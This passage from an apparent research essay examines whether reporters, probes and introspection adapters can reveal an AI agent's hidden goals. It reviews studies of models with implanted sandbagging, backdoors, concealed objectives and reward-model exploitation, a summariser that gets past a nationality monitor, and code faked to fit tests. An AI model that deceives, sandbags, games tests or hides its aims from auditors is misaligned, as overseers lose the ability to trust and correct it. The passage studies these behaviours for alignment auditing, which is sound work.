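| Episode | Is the diamond in the room? | The agent's goal | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Picture | 0.9 | 0.7 |
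| 2 | Yes | Picture | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | No | Picture | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | No | Picture | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Feature A averages 0.85 when the diamond is there and 0.15 when it isn't, so it is a good candidate for the agent's record of the diamond. Feature B might be the agent's record of its goal, but many features could stay the same in every episode, so it might equally register that the agent is indoors, or do nothing at all. To find the feature that tracks the goal, researchers would have to compare episodes in which the agent wanted the picture with episodes in which it wanted something else, but its goal is the same in every episode. A feature's correlation with the goal is also undefined, because the formula divides by the goal's standard deviation, which is zero.

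This is a problem for probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. Chalmers describes a probe for a network that plays the board game Othello. The researchers knew the position in each game, so they could train the probe to tell whether a particular square, such as e4, held a black tile. When they altered the activity to represent a white tile instead, the network chose moves that suited a white tile, which suggests that it was using this information. But any goal the network had was presumably the same in every game, so the games offered no contrasting examples for training a probe to detect it.

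Chalmers notes that training a probe requires knowing the truth about what it is meant to detect. He thinks probes work for belief-like states, but that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals "in the absence of independent information about goals and the like". As the table shows, one reason is that even with that information, a single agent gives researchers only one value of the goal to work with.

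They could get more values by training more agents. Suppose each agent has a million features that are either on or off, and researchers can match each feature in one agent with its counterpart in the next. One feature records the goal, and is on for "picture" and off for "diamond". The rest are on or off at random, like coin tosses. With $n$ labelled agents, an irrelevant feature has a chance of $1/2^n$ of agreeing with every label, so the expected number of false matches is about

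$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{2^n}.$$

| Labelled agents | Expected false matches |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 977 |
| 20 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.001 |

Thirty labels would therefore be enough in this idealised case. Thirty would also be enough to find a feature that records whether the diamond is in the room, if the irrelevant features vary at random between episodes. A person could watch the thirty episodes needed for those labels in an afternoon, but labels for the goal require thirty trained agents and someone who knows the goal of each.

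A realistic reporter might need far more. Christiano and colleagues use 10,000 training examples as an illustration when they discuss how many labelling errors a method can tolerate. They also want a solution to add only a little to the computation needed to train the original system, and training 10,000 extra systems of the same size would add far more. Developers could train smaller agents instead, but a reporter trained on small agents might not work on a large one.

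The calculation also assumes that features match up between agents. Agents fine-tuned from the same model may be similar enough for this, but separately trained networks can store the same information in quite different ways. Christiano and colleagues point out that a direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. It might tell whether the diamond is there by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would produce gibberish on another predictor. A human simulator works with almost any predictor, because it needs only the actions and the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters that work with too many predictors, because this suggests a human simulator. A dataset of many models would instead reward reporters that work with all of them.

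Finally, if training had succeeded in every agent, a feature recording what the *developers* wanted would match all thirty labels too.

Instead of relying on correlation, researchers could change feature B by hand and see whether the agent starts fighting thieves who carry photographs. This would create the variation that training didn't provide, without requiring labelled goals. But researchers would still need a short list of features to try and, as with the painting, a test that can distinguish the agent's own goal from its beliefs about a thief's goal.

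A probe can also give too simple an answer. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) observes that linear probes can address whether a model has a misaligned objective, but not what that objective is. An owner who knew only that the vault agent had some goal other than keeping the diamond safe would have good reason to switch it off, but wouldn't know what it might do in the meantime.

### Waiting for the answer

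People can often settle a disputed fact by waiting or by getting better instruments. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position. The vault's owner can likewise open the door on Friday and have a jeweller examine whatever is on the pedestal. Each check gives a correct label for a question that was too hard to answer earlier.

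Goals are harder than facts to check later, because the agent's behaviour may still fit several goals. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes this as a basic limit on inferring a reward function from behaviour, since many reward functions can explain the same actions equally well. In the extreme case, a reward function that values all outcomes equally makes every action optimal, so no behaviour could rule it out. If the vault agent lets a thief leave with the diamond, the owner can probably conclude that the agent wasn't trying to keep the diamond safe. But the agent might have been trying to keep a diamond on camera, to avoid a fight, or to obey whoever was in the room.

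To test a detector for strategic deception, researchers need examples of models that are definitely deceiving someone on purpose, and of models that definitely aren't. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that we don't have enough of these labelled examples, because every such label is partly a claim about what a model believes and wants.

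One of their examples is a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to hide the bias, or it may just have picked up a habit of being harsher about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess the latter, but say it would take further investigation to tell. Anyone who reads the summaries can see that they are biased, but the label for the model's goal is still in dispute.

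They explain the difficulty by comparing AI systems with animals. We can usually safely assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, so we can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires.

An important exception is that some models reason in writing before they act, and may write that they intend to mislead somebody. Smith and colleagues accept that this generally makes the label unambiguous, so current models provide at least some labelled cases of aims that nobody implanted. But if researchers rely on written reasoning alone, they will label as harmless any deception that the model didn't write about. A detector that only recognised talk of deception would get a perfect score on that dataset and still miss an agent that never wrote its plan down.

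### Goals that change with the prompt

One objection is that many AI systems don't have one fixed goal. A language model might guard a diamond in the morning and count visitors in the afternoon because its instructions changed. Researchers could then collect thousands of examples from a single model, each with a different goal and with the instruction as its label. Labeled data would then be as easy to collect for questions about goals as for questions about the world.

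This is a reasonable objection to the claim that goals are constant within a model, and it suggests a useful experiment. If a model stores the tasks it receives in prompts in the same format as any lasting goals of its own, a reporter trained on the tasks might be able to read the lasting goals too. Whether the formats match is an empirical question.

But the labels are less certain than they look. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt that tells the model it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a breach that nobody else knows about, and the President arrives to ask whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and calm face. The model seems to have been writing fiction, and its actual aim may have been to write a good scene for the user, so the label "goal: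 deceive the President" could be wrong.

Prompts can change a model's beliefs as well as its goals. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty convincing it otherwise, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself. By contrast, after prompts like the one about the President, the model almost always called itself Gemini again when told it could stop roleplaying. A researcher who varies the prompt to get a range of goals may therefore get a mixture of new goals, new beliefs and roleplay, without knowing which is which.

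The owner also worries most about whatever stays the same across prompts. A model that guards diamonds and counts visitors on request may do both to be helpful, or to get good ratings. That motive would be the same in the thousands of examples, and none of the labels would record it. If the motive did change, for instance whenever the model thought nobody was watching, the owner would still need to find out when it changed and to what.

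### A solution that needs no labels

A defender of premise 4 could say that the focus on labels misses the point of ELK, because Christiano and colleagues never expected to label the hard cases. If a method could produce honest answers about undetectable thefts without any labelled examples of them, it might also produce honest answers about goals without labelled examples.

In principle this is right. If someone proved that a method always produces a reporter that passes on whatever the system knows, the owner wouldn't need goal labels, or even a test record. Premise 4 would hardly matter, because the proof would justify confidence in the method. The owner would learn the agent's goal as long as the agent knew it and asking about it counted as a proper question.

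No one has such a method yet, and the existing proposals may work less well for goals. Several of them, including the penalty on computing time, are meant to make honesty the easier option, because a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about the diamond.

For a question about goals, the dishonest answer takes almost no computation. The reporter can output "It is trying to protect the diamond" every time, without simulating anyone. The true answer, "It is trying to keep a diamond on camera", is also one fixed sentence, so a penalty on complexity or computing time doesn't favor it over the false one. Checking for consistency across situations doesn't help either, because neither answer changes from one situation to the next.

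The best reply is that an honest reporter would use one general procedure to translate whatever the agent represents, rather than storing either sentence. A false answer about the goal would then be an exception that made the reporter more complicated. This reply would work if translating the agent's goal required nothing beyond what the reporter already needed for diamonds and doors. But if the goal exists only in the way the agent ranks its plans, the reporter would need an extra procedure to find it and put it into words, and storing a sentence would probably be simpler.

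So a good record on questions about the world is evidence against a reporter that simulates the owner on every subject. It is much weaker evidence against a reporter that translates faithfully in answer to questions about the vault but gives a fixed sentence in answer to questions about the agent.

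## What training on models with implanted goals has shown

A reporter that gave the same answer about every agent would fail a test on many agents with different, known goals. Researchers can make such a test set by implanting a behaviour or goal in copies of a model and using a description of what they implanted as the label. They can't collect one from goals that arose on their own. The vault's owner could therefore rely on a reporter trained this way only if its success carried over to goals that nobody chose.

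### One reporter for hundreds of models

According to *Introspection Adapters*, a lack of correct labels has made it hard to train models to describe themselves on a large scale. The researchers addressed this by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B Instruct into many versions, which fell into eight categories.

| Category | Models | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Deliberately underperforms on maths |
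| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors, but only when fixing spelling |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless distracting habits |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Rules of thumb | 98 | Always picks the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
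| Harmless roleplay | 100 | Acts as a medical expert who stresses safety |

There are 682 models in total. To produce one that plays down car safety problems, for example, the researchers instructed the original model to do so and fine-tuned a copy on its replies. The copy then played down these problems without the instruction. Each label is a short first-person description, such as "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".

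The researchers then trained a second set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, which attaches to any of these models and makes it describe its implanted behaviour. Each training example consists of a model $M_i$, a general question $x$ about how it behaves, and the correct answer $y$. Let $M$ be the original model, $\Delta_i$ the weights that implant behaviour $i$, and $A$ the adapter. Training minimises

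$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(M_i,x,y)}\left[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\oplus$ means attaching extra weights to a model. The loss is low when each model, with the adapter attached, gives a high probability to its own correct answer. Only $A$ changes during this training. In a second stage, the researchers had the adapter produce reports about models they had kept back, and trained it to prefer the accurate reports to the inaccurate ones.

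Many of the models get the same questions but should give different answers, so $A$ can't do well by memorizing a single answer. Its answer has to depend on $\Delta_i$.

Each label still requires its own model, but here that model is only a short fine-tune of an existing one. An adapter trained on 40% of the models did as well on unfamiliar models as one trained on all of them. The variety of training models mattered more than their number, up to a point. With a smaller starting model, Qwen3-14B, training on seven categories instead of one raised the share of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new models from the training categories. On models of a different kind, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped rising.

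The adapter seems to bring out information that the models already have. On Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed pattern to the activity of a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common. A fixed pattern contains nothing about any particular model's behaviour, so the specific content of the reports must come from the models themselves. This gives some support to treating self-knowledge as a kind of latent knowledge, at least for behaviours.

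### Results on AuditBench

The main test of the adapter used 56 models from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing methods of finding hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or withholding information from people who might harm animals. They implanted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used one of two kinds of further training to make each model less likely to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

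A separate language model acts as the investigator. It talks to the target model, uses whatever tool the researchers give it, and then makes ten guesses about the implanted behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. With the introspection adapter, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internal activity.

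That lead may not have lasted. In a later version of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time with a tool that gets the target model to continue many pieces of raw text instead of answering questions, and 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. They did not include the adapter in that comparison.

When the researchers graded the adapter's own reports, they found at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. But they told the grader to accept a description that matched only the subject of the implanted behaviour. For example, if the behaviour is to withhold information from people who might harm animals, a model gets credit for predicting that it will mention animal welfare in every conversation. This standard is sensible for an investigator who will follow up the lead, but too loose for the vault's owner, because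 the report "I care a great deal about diamonds" would pass whichever goal the agent had.

Labels made by implanting can also be wrong. Some models in the rare quirks category never showed their labelled quirk when the researchers tested them, though leaving those models out of the training set made no clear difference. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used the Qwen3-14B versions of the AuditBench models. They first checked how clearly each model showed its labelled behaviour, using criteria fixed in advance, and continued with seven of them. Researchers can discover that implanting a behaviour failed by watching for the behaviour. To check whether they had implanted a goal, they would need to rule out other goals that lead to the same behaviour.

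### Sixteen behaviours and no objective

One of the models the researchers tested comes closest to having an implanted goal. Marks and colleagues built the first version in 2025 for an exercise in which teams of people tried to work out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

The model's hidden objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models can be biased, giving high scores to things people don't want. The researchers invented 52 such biases, such as high scores for recipes that include chocolate and for answers that end with film recommendations. They trained the model in three stages.

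1. The model learned to predict documents describing all 52 biases.
2. It learned to prefer answers that exploited the biases to answers that didn't. The researchers left five of the biases out of this stage.
3. It learned not to reveal what it was doing.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five omitted biases more often. Training had not rewarded it for exploiting them, and it had learned about them only from the documents. This is some evidence that it had learned more than a list of habits, since an aim such as "write whatever a reward model would like" would explain its behaviour on all 52.

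The researchers attached the introspection adapter to this model and asked it 100 general questions about itself. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one of the five omitted from the second stage. Without the adapter, they disclosed two. Even with the adapter, none of the answers stated that the model was trying to score well with reward models. *Introspection Adapters* describes this as finding the "symptomatic behaviors" but not the "less salient core objective".

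Sheshadri and colleagues think the model knew its objective, because before the third stage it would talk about reward models when questioned. In their example, a user asks why it had added odds to a percentage and recommended documentaries. The model attributes this to biases in the reward models used to train it, and cites a University of Oxford study that appears in its training documents.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, and it doesn't show that the model believed "I am trying to please reward models". The model was using a theory it had read to explain what had *caused* its habits, and in the same answer it denied having any explicit rule about odds. Someone who has read that shoppers prefer the right-most stockings can explain their own choice the same way, even if they never aimed for the right-hand side of the table.

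Alternatively, the model may have known its objective, and the third stage of training kept that knowledge out of its answers. Some evidence from inside the network supports this. Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature of the finished model's activity that switched on both when the model exploited many different biases and when it processed the documents describing them. So the connection between the biases and the documents seems to have survived the training against confession. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, so it isn't specific to the goal.

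The adapter's training may also be a cause. It had learned to report one behaviour per model and had never been trained to find a single aim behind dozens of behaviours. Its training labels occasionally mentioned a purpose, such as downplaying fire risks "to cause harm", but in those cases the purpose was part of the role the model had learned to play.

The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Whichever is right, the vault's owner couldn't work out the agent's goal from a truthful list of its habits, because the list would fit either goal.

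### When every copy has the same behaviour

In the experiments so far, the adapter learned about one starting model and then had to report what further training had added to it. But the vault agent's goal arose before any fine-tuning, when the agent learned to guard the vault, so every copy that the developers fine-tuned would have it too.

The researchers tested a version of this problem with two of the AuditBench behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted the tests. Neither model ever described its behaviour when the researchers questioned it without an adapter. In one condition, they trained an adapter on model versions that lacked the behaviour, then attached the adapter to a model that had the behaviour. That model described its behaviour correctly in 22%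 of answers for one behaviour and 26% for the other.

In the second condition, they started with the model that had the behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of it to have other behaviours, trained an adapter to report those, and attached the adapter to the starting model. The correct description now appeared in only 8% and 10% of answers.

A drop makes sense because every training example paired a model that had the behaviour with a label that didn't mention it, so the adapter could have learned not to report the behaviour. As the researchers say, it is more surprising that the rates stayed above zero. This suggests that training on implanted cases can teach something about self-description in general.

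An owner would still have trouble using answers that are right 8–10% of the time, because the adapter also produces false reports. When the researchers attached it to the original Llama model, which had none of the implanted behaviours, the answers often described behaviours from the training set. In a related test, they attached an adapter to two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately. Deliberate underperformance was reported in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't deliberately underperform, but the details mostly came from the adapter's training examples and not from what the two models did.

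The mix of labels in the training set also affected the answers. Adding harmless roleplay to the training categories reduced the average rate of correct reports about AuditBench models with harmful behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. If so, a developer whose labelled agents mostly wanted to keep diamonds safe might train a reporter that too readily attributes the same goal to a new agent.

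The owner already has two candidate goals in mind, so they could avoid some of this difficulty by asking a narrower question, such as "Is your goal to keep a diamond on camera?" The researchers trained one adapter partly on questions of this form, which described a behaviour and asked whether the model had it, and its answers were over 90% accurate. But those questions were about behaviours that researchers had implanted and could describe exactly.

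### Admitting to an objective in the prompt

Premise 4 requires that honesty about ordinary facts spreads to goals. The success of introspection adapters doesn't show this, because they learn from labelled answers about models' own behaviour. *Spilling the Beans* tests it more directly. The researchers wrote 385 factual questions at high-school level and made two short conversations from each, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, none of which mentions a goal.

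The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors. Its prompt told it to use only American Airlines, even though this cost far more, and to keep this instruction secret. In another, it acted as a tutor and had to get the user's email address. Afterward, the researchers asked it to choose between two statements, one of which was "I have hidden goals beyond helping the user".

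They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines two others. Recall is the share of models with a hidden objective that admitted to having one. Precision is the share of admissions that were correct. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose that 97 out of 100 models with a hidden objective admit it, and one out of 100 models without a hidden objective falsely claims to have one. Then recall is 0.97, precision is 97/98, or about 0.99, and F1 is 0.98. F1 is high only if both recall and precision are high, so models can't score well by always confessing.

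The fine-tuned model's average score was 0.98. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0, because it never admitted to a hidden objective. The researchers also divided each objective into three details and asked follow-up questions. The fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the job, and the original revealed none.

This looks like the transfer that premise 4 predicts. Training on mistakes that anyone could check produced honest answers about objectives, with no labelled objectives.

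But the objective was in the prompt, so the model could confess by repeating it, as it could repeat any other fact it had read there. The scoring fits this interpretation, because a confession counted as correct if the prompt contained a hidden objective, whether or not the model had achieved it. Success rates on the jobs ranged from 45% to 100%. The researchers accept that their method elicits what a model has been instructed to do.

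Another of their experiments shows this more clearly. They had the original GPT-4.1 do the jobs, then gave the transcripts to the fine-tuned model and questioned it as though it had done the jobs itself. It detected hidden objectives nearly as well as before and revealed fewer details, though still far more than the original model did. The transcript alone was therefore mostly enough, even though the model answering the questions had never acted on the objective.

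The model that books the expensive flights may also have turned the instruction in its prompt into a goal that guides its choices, but the experiment doesn't show whether the confession came from that goal or from the prompt. The vault agent has no such instruction to read. According to *Spilling the Beans*, the results might not carry over to objectives acquired in training, and the method can work only if the model can put its objective into words.

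Some of the confessions may also reflect weaker obedience, since confessing meant ignoring an instruction in the prompt. After the fine-tuning, the model followed its system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. The researchers doubt that weaker obedience was the main cause of the confessions.

A last experiment in the paper, which bears on how to label goals, found that the useful labels were the ones that matched what the model believed. The researchers chose very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, so that it apparently believed the answer. Most of the model's new honesty about hidden objectives disappeared when they trained it to call those answers false, which was correct but contrary to its belief. Training it to call them true brought much of the honesty back.

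A label for an implanted goal records what the researchers put in. If the model has no belief about that goal, or a mistaken one, training on the label could teach it to say something it doesn't believe. The adapter's training has no safeguard against this, and a reporter trained on such labels might become more accurate about implanted goals but less honest in general.

### Changes that nobody implanted

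Fine-tuning can have side effects. For example, training a model on ordinary customer-service conversations may also make it more willing to help with fraud. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters to report such side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models' creators had many different purposes, so there was no list of implanted behaviours to use as labels.

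Yoshida and colleagues built the labels from measurements. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and privacy violations, and had a language model score each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully compliant). Let $e_c(M_i)$ be a fine-tuned model's average score in category $c$, and $e_c(M_0)$ the average for the model it was made from. The change is

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0).$$

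The adapter had to classify the model as safer, riskier or about the same as before. A rise in the average on fraud from 1.5 to 2.0, for example, meant the model had become riskier in that category.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on models that were not used to train the adapters. The "new" categories were not used in training either.

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
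| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| A probe of the model's internal activity | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| A standard introspection adapter | 71.6 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 43.6 |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The new adapter did much better, but on Gemma it barely beat always giving the most common answer when the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues also asked for written accounts of how a model's behaviour had changed, which a probe can't produce. Both kinds of adapter improved these accounts in every setting.

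Unlike the standard adapter, the new one processes the original model's activity separately from the change that fine-tuning made to it. That suits a question about what has changed since an earlier version. For the vault agent, the earlier version would be a copy saved before it learned to guard the vault, if the developers had kept one. The difference between the two versions would include the agent's goal, mixed in with everything it had learned about locks, thieves and cameras.

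These results show that reporters can learn about side effects as well as implanted behaviour, though not yet very reliably. They provide little evidence about goals, because a model that has started to help with more fraud would get the same label whether it had become more obedient, become worse at recognising fraud, or adopted the goal of making frauds succeed.

Kane and colleagues also studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately implanted, without asking the model anything. They fine-tuned a small part of a model's adapter on blatant examples of a behaviour and measured how much of that behaviour the model picked up compared with training the whole adapter. A model that already has a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly.

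They tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adapter brought the model to 64% of the level it reached with full training. The figure was 0% for lashing out angrily and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in this model. The method also picked out Gemma 3 27B's tendency to express distress in long conversations.

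This method might also be usable on goals. The vault's owner could train copies of the agent on a few episodes in which a guard ignores a thief with a photograph, and see how quickly the copies learned to do the same. An agent that already wanted only the picture should learn faster than one that wanted the diamond safe. The owner would need a second agent for comparison, and would have to think of the photograph first. Kane and colleagues have tested the method only on behaviours, and have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

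### From implanted to natural, and from behaviour to goal

These experiments differ from the vault owner's case in two ways. Researchers implanted most of the behaviours and objectives in the experiments, whereas the agent's goal arose by itself. The owner also wants to know what the agent is trying to bring about, but most of the correct answers in the experiments described what a model does.

| Experiment | Origin of what the researchers looked for | What they found out |
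| --- | --- | --- |
| Introspection adapter on AuditBench | Implanted | Behaviours |
| Introspection adapter on the model that exploits reward-model biases | Implanted | 16 of 52 behaviours, but not the objective |
| Introspection adapter on its own starting model | Implanted, but present in every training example | Behaviours, much less often |
| *Spilling the Beans* | Written in the prompt | Objectives, possibly by reading them back |
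| Yoshida and colleagues | Mostly not deliberately implanted | Changes in rates of behaviour |
| Kane and colleagues, on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 3 | Not deliberately implanted | Behaviours that the researchers named in advance |

Closing both gaps at once is hard because each available source of labels works only if one gap stays open. Yoshida and colleagues could label changes that nobody had planned because they could measure those changes in behaviour. Researchers could label the objective of exploiting reward models because they had trained it into the model. Neither source of labels is usually available for an objective that arose by itself.

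Researchers could make progress on the second gap alone by training agents that behave alike but have different goals. They might train half of a set of vault agents on episodes in which thieves cover the camera lens with photographs and only the real diamond earns a reward, and the other half on episodes in which the picture is enough to earn it. On ordinary nights, all the agents would behave the same way. A reporter that had learned only to describe this ordinary behaviour would do no better than chance at telling the two halves apart, so a high score would show that it had learned more than that. None of these studies trained a reporter on pairs of agents like these.

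A high score would still only cover goals that developers had implanted. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, which may make their 56 models easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerged more diffusely. They also found that, before any training against confession, models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour confessed in about 51% of answers, compared with about 9% for models that had learned from demonstrations. Models trained on documents could repeat the descriptions they had read. Those trained on demonstrations had seen only examples of the behaviour, and an agent that learned its goal by trial and error in a vault would also have had no description to repeat.
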